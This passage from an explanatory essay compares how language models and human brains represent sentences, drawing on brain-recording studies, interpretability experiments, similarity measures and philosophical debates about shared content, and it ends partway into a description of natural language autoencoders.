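In the last three regions, the deeper the layer, the later the activity it predicted best. In the temporal pole, the first layer best predicted activity about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer best predicted activity about 400 milliseconds after. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a match before the word begins could reflect either the listener's anticipation of the word or traces of earlier words, and their method can't easily separate the two. They found the same ordering with Llama 2, and with words that GPT2-XL had failed to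 predict.

A correlation of 0.85 here describes only the order in which GPT2-XL's layers reach their best predictions of brain activity, not how accurate those predictions are. Layers that all predict weakly could still peak in perfect order. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so the 48 points aren't independent and the very small p-values probably overstate the certainty. But the effect of layer remained significant in another analysis by Goldstein and colleagues, which allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients.

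They also tested a simpler explanation, that early layers mostly represent the previous word, late layers the current word, and the layers between them a mixture of the two. They created 10,000 sets of artificial middle layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers followed the timing of brain activity significantly better than the blends did, so simple blending doesn't explain the result.

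*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that this correspondence emerges as models get larger and that word predictability alone doesn't explain it.

The ordering is some evidence of similarity at Marr's algorithmic level, since information seems to become available in a similar sequence in both systems. However, Goldstein and colleagues point out that the model carries out its sequence across separate layers, while the brain appears to carry out a similar sequence over time within one area. This may fit better with a recurrent network, which reuses the same components at each step. The podcast was also not designed to separate word meanings from sentence structure, so a model that was poor at telling who did what to whom might still match the brain fairly well on most of it.

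### Same words, different meanings

Fodor and colleagues designed their sentences to make that separation. They scanned 39 people with a powerful fMRI machine and excluded nine for inattention or head movement, leaving 30. Each participant read 108 sentences, usually four times each. The sentences formed six sets of 18, each based on a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details or replaced a word, and others swapped the roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment.

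Using RSA, the researchers compared the brain activity with four ways of representing a sentence:

- an average of static word embeddings, which ignores word order;
- the activations of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with results averaged over five of them;
- a graph of the relations between the participants and the event;
- a hybrid that sorts words by role, such as agent or patient, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each role.

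Across all 5,778 pairs, the averaged words and the transformers matched the brain equally well, because most pairs came from different sets and could be separated by vocabulary alone. The 918 pairs within a set were harder to separate. For these pairs, the table shows correlations with activity in the brain's language regions and with similarity ratings from a separate group of 502 people.

| Representation | Brain activity | People's ratings |
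|---|---|---|
| Averaged words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with separate roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative value means that pairs the model represents as more alike tend to produce less similar brain activity. The averaged words do worst because they represent a sentence and its role-swapped version almost identically. The transformers make a similar but smaller error. Before the study, the researchers had predicted the order of the averaged words, the transformers and the hybrid. They conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence representation like the brain's.

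Fodor and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between people's similarity ratings and brain activity was also close to zero, falling between those of the transformers and the hybrid. The ratings were highly consistent across people, so noise in them can't explain this. It may matter that the raters saw sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read one at a time. But if human judgements of meaning hardly match human brain activity on this measure, a model's failure to match brain activity is weak evidence that it represents sentences differently than people do.

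The hybrid's success is also weaker evidence against language models than it seems, because Fodor and colleagues used GPT-4 to assign each word to its role. When they separately asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 on the difficult pairs, higher than any representation in the table. GPT-4 could therefore tell these sentences apart much as people do. They couldn't compare GPT-4's activations with brain activity because OpenAI hasn't published the model, so the human-like ratings and the activations that differ from the brain's come from different models. Fodor and colleagues say their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles.

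The brain correlations are small, and some of the match may come from how the sentences look. For the difficult pairs, the graph matched activity in the visual cortex better than activity in any other region. But the four representations kept roughly the same order when the researchers controlled for similarity in the visual cortex.

### Words and roles in a model's activations

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for roles inside the models. They started from what cognitive scientists call the binding problem. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the lists of numbers for its words, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" would give the same total, so the network needs a way to attach each word to its position.

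One solution is a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, developed in the late 1980s. It gives every role a list of numbers too, and multiplies each number in the word's list by each number in the role's list. Suppose "dog" is (1, 2), "man" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb:

- dog as subject, (1, 0, 2, 0), plus man as object, (0, 3, 0, 1), gives (1, 3, 2, 1);
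- man as subject, (3, 0, 1, 0), plus dog as object, (0, 1, 0, 2), gives (3, 1, 1, 2).

The two sentences now have different totals, while simple addition would give (4, 3) for both.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a formula of this kind could replace a model's real activations. They chose the possible roles by hand, then fitted the lists for words and roles and a final linear step to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the activations. For the decisive test, they replaced the activations with the formula's output and checked whether the model's answers stayed correct.

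The researchers examined seven models, including Gemma-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, an openly available model from OpenAI. In the tests on all seven, they replaced only the activation at the full stop (or, in some tests, at the end of a list). They then passed the result to a separate network, which they had trained to reconstruct the sentence, rather than back to the language model. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was always correct. For more varied sentences, a formula based on each word's position, counted from both ends, worked better than one based on grammatical roles. The activation at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order. A later step could use that order to work out who did what, but the order alone doesn't determine it.

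The stronger evidence comes from tests of GPT-OSS on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three ways of rewriting sentences, including turning an active sentence into a passive one. The researchers replaced the activations for the task's input at every layer, and GPT-OSS itself produced the answer. With roles suited to each task, the largest fall in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Press reports were therefore right that performance barely changed, but the result covers one model on six narrow tasks.

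McCoy and colleagues then changed parts of the activations. For a sentence about a spy who helped a clever poet, they subtracted the numbers for "clever" as a description of the object and added those for "clever" as a description of the subject. If this worked, GPT-OSS would answer as if the sentence were about a clever spy. Moving part of a sentence from the object to the subject in this way worked in 98.0% of cases for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The Insider, a news outlet, reported an average of 90% for such changes, but the paper's average of 90.3% covers 31 types of change, some of which replaced a word or a number and left the roles unchanged.

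These interventions meet Harding's criterion of use, because the model's answers depend on the information about roles. In a further experiment, changes worked well when they followed the sentence's grammatical structure, but not when they followed only word order. So GPT-OSS was using more than word order, at least in the two sentence tasks the researchers checked.

No people took part in this research. The Insider says human thinking works in a similar way, but McCoy and colleagues say they can't make strong claims about the brain without looking for the same structure in brain recordings. Also, most of the roles in their sentence tasks are grammatical. In "The man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject but not the biter. A model could track subjects and objects without representing an active sentence and its passive paraphrase in the same way.

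### How role information can coexist with a word-driven pattern

The results for GPT-OSS and those of Denning and colleagues can both be true of the same model, though they seem to conflict. In the models Denning and colleagues studied, a sentence's representation was closer to that of its role swap than to that of its passive paraphrase. Suppose an activation has four numbers. The first two show whether "dog" and "man" are present, the third is positive if the dog bites and negative if the man does, and the fourth shows whether the sentence is passive.

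| Sentence | "dog" | "man" | Biter | Passive | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| The man bit the dog. | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.96 |

The swap is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, because the number for the biter is small and hardly affects the total. But a later layer can give that number a large weight and identify the biter correctly every time. An intervention that reversed its sign would turn the original into the swap. Cosine similarity doesn't reweight the numbers, so a small one barely affects it, even though the model's next step may depend almost entirely on that number.

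Role information can also be in a part of the model that the comparison leaves out, such as the attention head in BERT. When McCoy and colleagues replaced a word in GPT-OSS, changing only the activations at that word worked almost as well as changing those at other words too. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they also changed the activations at other words. Information about roles is evidently spread across the sentence, so the activation at the full stop contains only part of it.

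This doesn't fully explain why Denning and colleagues' classifiers did little better than guessing when they used the activations. Those classifiers were linear and were tested on sentence structures that weren't in their training data. McCoy and colleagues used a far more powerful network to reconstruct simple sentences, which all had the same structure. The two studies also used different models. No study has yet run both tests on the same model and sentences.

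### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

The four-number example also shows how two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. A brain region might have the same four numbers as the model, except that the number for the biter is ten times larger, at 2 or −2. In this region, the paraphrase would be close to the original, with a similarity of 0.93, and the swap would be far from it, at −0.33. An encoding model could predict the region perfectly by multiplying the model's number for the biter by ten. RSA would give a rank correlation of −0.5 on the three pairs of sentences, because the model and the region rank the pairs so differently by similarity.

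Goldstein and colleagues used encoding models and Fodor and colleagues used RSA, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The same information could be present in the model and the brain but have much more influence on the brain's overall pattern. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a general explanation for the difference, which is that ridge regression can absorb changes that RSA retains. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also retains these changes. It starts from the same table of similarities between items as RSA but processes it differently. RSA and CKA agree when two systems are almost perfectly aligned, but can disagree otherwise because they discard different information.

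*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) found that what counts as a good score depends on both the measure and the dataset. One measure, CKA, depends heavily on the directions in which the data vary most, so a model can score well by matching those and missing the rest. A stricter measure, angular Procrustes similarity, rotates one set of points to fit another without stretching individual directions. On one dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not vice versa.

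Researchers who use the same method can still measure similarity in different ways, and the choice sometimes affects the result. Fodor and colleagues compared the same sentence graphs using two similarity measures. The graphs matched the brain relatively well with one measure and poorly with the other. When the researchers replaced cosine similarity with another measure for the transformers, however, the results changed little.

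*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) reports that RSA, CKA and a Procrustes measure ranked the same set of models in roughly the same order. But much of this agreement came from the gap between trained models and controls, and the rankings differed substantially once the controls were removed. The models included a codec and one trained on music, so the result may not carry over to models of text. Still, measures that can distinguish a trained model from a control may be unable to show which of two trained models is more like the brain.

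### Replies in defence of the comparison

Defenders of brain-model comparison can accept many of these criticisms and respond with better controls. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) argues that the match between brains and models is specific to human language. If the match came only from fitting many numbers to a noisy signal, it should also appear with material that isn't language. Flexible fitting is also a poor explanation for the ordering of layers that Goldstein and colleagues found, since every layer had the same number of weights.

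Another response is to change how well a model matches the brain and observe what else changes. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compared models trained to keep their match with brain activity against models trained to lose it. In one case, using the language model BERT and recordings of people reading *Harry Potter*, the match fell significantly in six participants, while the model's ability to predict text did not change significantly. Training could therefore remove whatever the encoding models had detected, and the model didn't need it in that form to predict words. This makes the match more interesting as a fact about the model, but good language performance isn't enough to infer a brain-like representation.

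Others want stricter standards. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) argues that prediction scores alone can't establish alignment, and proposes a series of tests that control for simpler features such as the rate of words. One test is whether a model's pattern of matches across the brain resembles the one another person's brain produces. Another person's brain is a more relevant standard than a perfect score, since two people's brains don't match perfectly either. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) also looks at patterns across regions, using both RSA and linear prediction, and argues that these patterns expose limits of current models.

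McCoy and colleagues suggest that their formula might predict brain activity, because it approximates language models, and language models predict brain activity. They are cautious because the two findings come from studies that used different sentences. The prediction could also fail if the formula captures one part of a model's activations while the brain activity matches another. Their method could test the prediction directly, by fitting the formula to brain recordings from people reading sentences with swapped roles.

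## Do shared judgements imply shared representations?

Shared judgements do not logically imply shared representations, because two systems can give the same answer to every question and still differ internally. A network with just two hidden units (numbers computed between its input and its output) is enough to show this.

### Rotating a hidden layer

Suppose a small network reads sentences about a dog and a man and identifies which one bit the other. Its first hidden unit is 1 when the dog bites and −1 when the man does. Its second is 1 for a passive sentence and 0 for an active one. The next layer adds the two units with weights 1 and 0, so a positive output means the dog and a negative output means the man.

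A second network rotates the hidden layer of the first, replacing each pair of numbers (a, b) with (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). Its next layer uses the weights 0.6 and 0.8 instead of the original ones, which undoes the rotation.

| Sentence | First network's units | Second network's units | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 |
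| The man bit the dog. | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 |
| The dog was bitten by the man. | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, −0.2) | −1 |

The outputs match for every input because rotating both the units and the weights leaves their weighted sum unchanged. Any other angle would also work, so there are infinitely many such networks. In a real network, the rotation has to come just before a step that takes weighted sums, since some other steps treat each unit separately, for example by setting negative numbers to zero.

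The individual units now encode different information. The first unit in the first network depends only on the biter, but the first unit in the second network falls from 0.6 to −0.2 when the sentence becomes passive, even though the dog still does the biting.

But the two networks differ only in format. In both, the original sentence is at a distance of 1 from its paraphrase and 2 from its swap, so their patterns of similarity are identical. A probe can recover the biter from either network. A researcher could make the man the biter in "The dog bit the man" by subtracting (2, 0) from the first network's units and (1.2, 1.6) from the second's, and both networks' answers would change. The two networks therefore meet all four grades of sameness, and the example refutes only the idea that systems with the same judgements must have matching units.

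Stretching a unit, as in the four-number example of the previous section, can change which sentences are closest without changing the outputs. The second grade then no longer holds, but the third and fourth still do.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out a more serious possible difference, in which two representations are equivalent on everything an observer normally sees but respond differently to interventions.

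### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) built a pair of networks like this. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one picture. That picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour, and nobody could produce such a record for a language model.

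The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose which ones to breed from. It draws a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout and random weights, then trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors, until it drew a skull that looked the same as the first.

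Each hidden unit also has one value per pixel, so the researchers could display it as a picture. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the skull became symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers that Kumar and colleagues describe as a disorganised patchwork.

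They then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several unconnected mechanisms handle the same regularity, and entangled because those mechanisms also alter features they shouldn't affect.

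Kumar and colleagues think the trained network is unlikely to be just a rotated version of the bred one, because the trained network's units contain a lot of fine detail that has nothing to do with the skull. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the units are rotated. Only the bred network continued to produce meaningful variations.

The experiment shows that identical behaviour on every possible input doesn't guarantee the same internal organisation. It is harder to say whether language models are like the trained skull. Kumar and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their first example comes from GPT-3, a model from 2020. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the total wrong all three times for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Three attempts per question is a very small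 sample. The answers were also right for one question and wrong for the other, so the example doesn't show the same behaviour arising from different internal organisation.

They add that such errors may disappear in larger models even if the fractures remain. If so, tests of behaviour can't show whether a model still has the fractures. A model could identify the biter correctly in every sentence while using one mechanism for dogs and another for snakes, and researchers would have to intervene on its internal states to find out.

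### Noise that a model recognises as an object

The skull networks agree on all their inputs, but nobody can test every input to a larger system. A person and a model may agree on everything a researcher tests and disagree elsewhere. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) devised a systematic way to look for such disagreements in vision and hearing.

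Metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. Feather and colleagues created the equivalent for artificial networks. They recorded a network's activations at one stage for a natural image, then gradually adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Every later stage then matched too, so the network put the adjusted noise in the same category as the original image.

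People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten vision networks tested, people recognised fewer of the metamers when the matched stage was later. With metamers from the last stages, people did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. Recognition declined similarly for two speech networks, where people tried to identify a word from a list of 793.

These networks have the wrong invariances, because they treat some things as alike that people treat as different. In a network that processes its input in one direction, a difference lost at one stage can't be recovered later. The image with activations matching those for an elephant didn't look like an elephant to people, so the late stages had not kept the information that people use to recognise one.

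Predicting brain activity well didn't make a network's late metamers recognisable to people. People failed to recognise those of five networks that ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark of such predictions when the experiments ran. The metamers that people found hard to recognise also tended to be hard for other networks to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has some invariances of its own, beyond those its task requires.

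The test was lenient in one respect, although it may seem unfair to judge a network on noise that it would never encounter in use. People only had to recognise what the image showed, and did not have to mistake it for the original. Changes to training and design made the metamers more recognisable but did not close the gap.

The results don't transfer automatically to reading. An image can change by a tiny amount, but text changes by at least one token at a time, so the same procedure doesn't work directly on sentences. By the same logic, though, a model and a person may agree on ordinary sentences and still differ in which other texts they would treat as equivalent.

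### Block's conversation machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every typed conversation of an hour or less in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list would be enormous but finite, because people can type only so many different sentences in an hour. The programmers could keep the replies consistent by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next sentence in it. After each further remark, the machine repeats this with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

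Block's machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list it takes its replies from. If someone asked it whether "The man was bitten by the dog" describes the same event as "The dog bit the man", it would say yes, but it has no single state that represents the dog as the biter in both sentences.

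Block also imagines Martians who write for our journals and whose films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He illustrates such a difference with two machines, one that draws inferences directly from English sentences and another that first translates them into a logical notation. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that the Martians are intelligent just because they work differently from people. He argues only that some internal processes rule out intelligence, however good the behaviour is. Similarly, two readers can share content even if they process it by different steps. This doesn't extend to a reader who only looks up answers, because that process is one that rules out shared content.

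No one could build such a machine, because if the other person had just 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, ten turns would require 10³⁰ branches. Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is arguing about what intelligence is. But the machine's size is a good reason to set it aside when asking how an actual language model works.

In Block's other example, which is harder to dismiss, a man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Block says that the more a system's performance echoes another's intelligence, the less it shows about the system's own. Language models learn from text by people who have already made many judgements of meaning, so a model that agrees with people on a familiar example could be echoing them. Testing on new sentences reduces this risk.

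### Can content be compared across different networks?

So far, "the same representation" has needed little explanation because the examples had only two hidden units or one picture. The number of neurons and the connections between them vary from person to person, and a model's units differ from neurons in both kind and number. Philosophers have argued about whether it makes sense to say that such different systems represent the same thing.

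In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that the positions of a neural network's activations in a space capture similarity of meaning. The activation for "dog" would lie near the one for "wolf" and far from the one for "lightbulb". This would explain why people tend to agree in their judgements of similarity, and why they recognise a word faster after seeing a related one.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor (not the Fodor of the brain-scanning study) and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that a position means something only within a particular space. To say that two people's states have the same position, we would first have to know that the dimensions of their spaces mean the same thing, and positions were supposed to solve that very problem.

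Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that we can compare networks by the distances between their representations instead of by their dimensions. If two networks place the same items at the same relative distances, it doesn't matter what their units mean or how many they have. Laakso and Cottrell correlated the distances in one network with those in the other, as in representational similarity analysis. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling one of the spaces doesn't change the correlation.

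Laakso and Cottrell tested this with networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compare to the senses of different species. Three represented the measured light in different ways. The fourth gave only each sample's number in a list ordered by colour.

Networks that used the same encoding of the measured light but started from different random weights developed very similar patterns of distances, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on different encodings were above 0.8. The number of hidden units also mattered little. In a second experiment with 3 to 10 units, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 for each of the two encodings tested.

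The similarity between "species" is less impressive than it looks, because the three encodings of light were already similar before training. Two of them correlated at nearly 1 with each other, and the third correlated at about 0.6 with both. The numbered list was a better test because it had almost nothing in common with the others. In the first experiment, networks trained on it were somewhat less similar to the rest. In the second, the correlation between networks trained on the list and networks trained on measured light was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell think was most likely caused by shorter training. Even so, networks that learned the same colour names had internal representations that ranged from weakly to strongly similar, depending on the input and the training.

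Churchland called the work a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999) argued in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of a neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property that things can have, such as hardness. Comparing distances may show how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states, but it doesn't follow that similar states are about similar things.

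Fodor and Lepore compare the question about brains to asking how tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, or how wooden and plastic pieces can both be pawns. These are examples of multiple realisability, in which different physical arrangements can perform the same function. Multiple realisability is one reason why differences between brains and chips don't rule out shared representations. But Fodor and Lepore argue that explaining how two things can perform the same function doesn't explain what gives a state its meaning.

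They also argue that matching positions wouldn't be enough even in a semantic space. Suppose two people's concepts of a rock have the same positions on three scales: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. The second person also has a scale for how alive things are, and thinks that rocks are livelier than turtles. It is doubtful that the two people have similar concepts of a rock, though their concepts match on every scale the first person has.

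Their third objection is that similar meanings can't replace identical ones. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true if Nixon is in a coma. A theory of meaning has to specify when a sentence is true, and sentences with similar meanings can be true in different circumstances.

The sentences about biting show why distances alone can't determine what a system represents. Suppose one system tracks the biter and another tracks the grammatical subject. If researchers test them only on active sentences, both systems will produce the same pattern of distances, because the subject of an active sentence about biting is always the biter. In "The man was bitten by the dog", the subject is the man but the biter is the dog, so including passive sentences like this one would make the patterns differ.

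Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light sometimes triggers the state that a dog usually triggers, we need a reason to say that the state represents a dog and has made a mistake, rather than that it represents "a dog or a horse in poor light". Correlation can't settle this, because the state correlates with both. Landau and Keren favour theories on which what a state represents depends on its function, including how later parts of the system use it. They cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a system can acquire such functions by learning and doesn't need an evolutionary history. On this view, a language model could have states that represent things, but to find out what they represent, we would have to study how the model uses them.

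Laakso and Cottrell answer part of the 1992 objection by showing that we can compare the organisation of two networks without matching their units. But Fodor and Lepore are right that the comparison doesn't establish what the states mean. They have no solution of their own, and say that nobody has a workable account of how to tell when two states have the same content. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly argue that representational similarity analysis can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism when researchers compare primate vision with artificial networks.

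### Do networks converge as they improve?

The examples so far show only what is possible, so a defender of the inference can accept them all and still argue that, in practice, systems that learn to do the same things well end up with similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis.

According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis treats images, texts and sounds as partial observations of one underlying reality. It holds that as models grow and improve, their representations get closer to the statistical structure of that reality and so become more alike, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. If this is right, people might be converging on the same structure, since they live in the same world.

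Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by finding the items closest to each item in both models, called its nearest neighbours, and calculating the proportion that the models shared. If four of the ten nearest neighbours are the same, the overlap is 0.4. They reported that this overlap increased with the models' performance, including between vision models and language models.

Later work has weakened the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can appear more alike just because they are larger. The first is width, the number of values in each activation. On many measures, two unrelated sets of activations get a score above zero by chance, and this score rises as the activations get longer relative to the number of test items. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected. With n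 items and k neighbours, its expected value for unrelated models is

k / (n − 1)

whatever the width. For ten neighbours among 1,000 items, that is about 1%.

The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 comparisons, and the best of that many scores can be high by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that one model's activation for a text about dogs might be paired with the other's activation for a text about bridges. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeated the shuffling many times, searching for the best layers each time, and counted only the part of the unshuffled score that exceeded what shuffling would normally produce.

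After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared. The overlap in nearest neighbours remained, even between vision and language models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near which. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures that still show convergence use a smaller scale than the others and also compare which items are neighbours rather than how far apart they are. It isn't clear which difference explains the result.

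*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the original link between better performance and greater similarity holds only for nearest-neighbour overlap, and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Landau and Keren go further, arguing that the evidence fits a more modest conclusion, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They think the correction by Gröger and colleagues supports their worry about content. But the correction deals with chance similarities between two models' activations, not with what those activations are about, so it doesn't affect the disjunction problem.

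Models can converge on something that people don't share. In the study by Denning and colleagues, for example, the four models all placed sentences closer to versions with the roles swapped than to paraphrases. Many models also learn from similar data in similar ways, so their convergence may reflect their training as much as the structure of the world.

Convergence makes shared representations more likely than if every network found its own solution. After the corrections, though, the only convergence that remains is an overlap in neighbours between models.

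### Agreement on an open-ended range of new cases

Another argument for the inference is based on how many sentences a competent reader can understand. With 1,000 nouns for people and 500 verbs, there are 1,000 × 999 × 500 sentences like "The painter pushed the chef", or nearly 500 million. If each noun can also take one of 200 adjectives, there are about 20 trillion. The largest model that Denning and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters, so it couldn't store a separate answer for each sentence. If it identified the right person in a random sample of new sentences, it would have to be reusing some structure across them.

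The answers also show some of the information the model must represent. A language model computes its answer from its final activation. If its answers reliably identify the painter as the one who pushed in one sentence, and the chef when the two nouns are swapped, the final activation must carry information that distinguishes the two sentences.

However, a large number of test sentences isn't enough. A program that always names the first noun would be right about all 20 trillion active sentences without representing who did what, but it would fail on the first passive. To rule out such shortcuts, the test has to include sentences for which a shortcut and a real representation of roles would give different answers. Minimal pairs are designed to do this.

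Even success on varied sentences wouldn't show that a model's representations have the same structure as a person's. Block's two inference machines could both handle endless new sentences, one in English and the other in logical notation. A model could also combine several mechanisms that each cover a large range of sentences, as Kumar and colleagues suggest. The argument makes a lookup table very implausible and shared content more likely, but it provides little evidence about format or about how unified the mechanism is. For GPT-OSS, the interventions by McCoy and colleagues are better evidence about unity, since the researchers could move an adjective from one role to another and usually predict the new answer.

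### How much should agreement count?

Both sides can be right if shared judgements are evidence for shared representations without being proof. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the same agreement would have been without them. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(agree | shared) / P(agree | not shared)

Here "shared" means that the person and the model have states with the same content and use them in the same way. The prior odds are how likely this seemed before the test, compared with the alternative. P(agree | shared) is the probability that they would agree on the test if this were true, and P(agree | not shared) is the probability that they would agree if it were false.

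The table uses invented numbers and starts from even odds.

| Test | P(agree) if shared | P(agree) if not shared | Ratio | Probability of "shared" after agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 58% | 14% |
| Minimal-pair test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.50 | 82% | 11% |

When a person and a model agree on the easy test, the odds that they share a representation barely change, because a system without that representation would probably have passed too. The minimal-pair test is much more informative, even though a system with the representation is slightly more likely to fail it than the easy test, perhaps because the sentences are harder.

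Passing more easy tests helps only if the tests are independent. Passing five independent easy tests would raise the probability to 82%, the same as passing one minimal-pair test. But if one shortcut is enough to pass all five, the last four add almost nothing, so thousands of agreements on similar questions can be weaker evidence than they seem.

Two people can also accept the same result and still disagree about whether representations are shared, if they started with different estimates of how likely that was. Someone who started at 10% would go up only to 33% after agreement on the minimal-pair test.

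Researchers can estimate the probability that a system agrees with people without sharing their representation by giving the test to systems that lack that representation. In the word-triplet study by Linhardt and colleagues, for example, a simple method that used no language model came fairly close to human performance, so the test was closer to easy than hard. The probability is higher still if a model saw the test questions and answers in training, because it may only be repeating the answers.

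Block's machine would agree with people whatever they asked, so no conversation within its time limit could lower the odds that we are talking to it rather than to a system with shared representations. We reject that possibility because its prior probability is close to zero. A fractured network like the one that drew the skull can also agree with people on everything, but it is small enough to exist, so its prior probability isn't negligible. Researchers need evidence from inside a network to tell whether it is fractured.

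Different kinds of evidence bear on different grades of sameness:

| Evidence | Grade it reaches |
|---|---|
| Agreement on easy questions | The same answers, on questions like those in the test |
| Agreement on varied minimal pairs and new sentences | The same answers over a wider range; indirect support for the same information |
| Matching distances, as in Laakso and Cottrell | The same pattern of similarities |
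| Overlapping neighbours, as in Gröger and colleagues | Part of the same pattern of similarities, between models |
| Probes | The same information, whether or not the system uses it |
| Metamers, as in Feather and colleagues | Evidence against the same answers on unusual inputs, and against the same information in late stages |
| Changes to weights, as in Kumar and colleagues | Evidence against the same causal role, in a pair of small networks |
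| Changes to activations, as in McCoy and colleagues | The causal role of information in a model |

Researchers cannot edit a reader's brain to make the man the biter and leave everything else unchanged, so the evidence about people for the fourth grade has to be weaker. They can instead change the sentence, or lead someone to misread it, and record which of the person's other answers change. If editing the model's activation changes the same answers and no others, that match is much harder to explain by a shortcut than agreement on the original question is.

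## How does a natural language autoencoder describe a passage, and would a human reader say the same?

Until recently, researchers who wanted to put an activation into words usually split it into parts and labelled each part. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions in activation space, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the features get their labels. A person or a language model looks at the texts where a feature is most active and notes what they have in common. A feature that responds to texts about bites, stings and scratches might be labelled "animal injuries". The labels can only cover features in the list, and they don't show how the parts fit together. The labels "dog", "man" and "animal injuries" would fit "The dog bit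 the man" and "The man bit the dog" equally well.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences rather than as a list of features, so its description can at least express relations such as who bit whom.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, start with three copies of the same language model. One stays as it is and supplies the activations. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The NLA then works in four steps:

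1. The unchanged model processes a text, and the researchers save the activation of one token at one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector (a list of numbers). The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the saved activation takes the place of that token's starting list of numbers.
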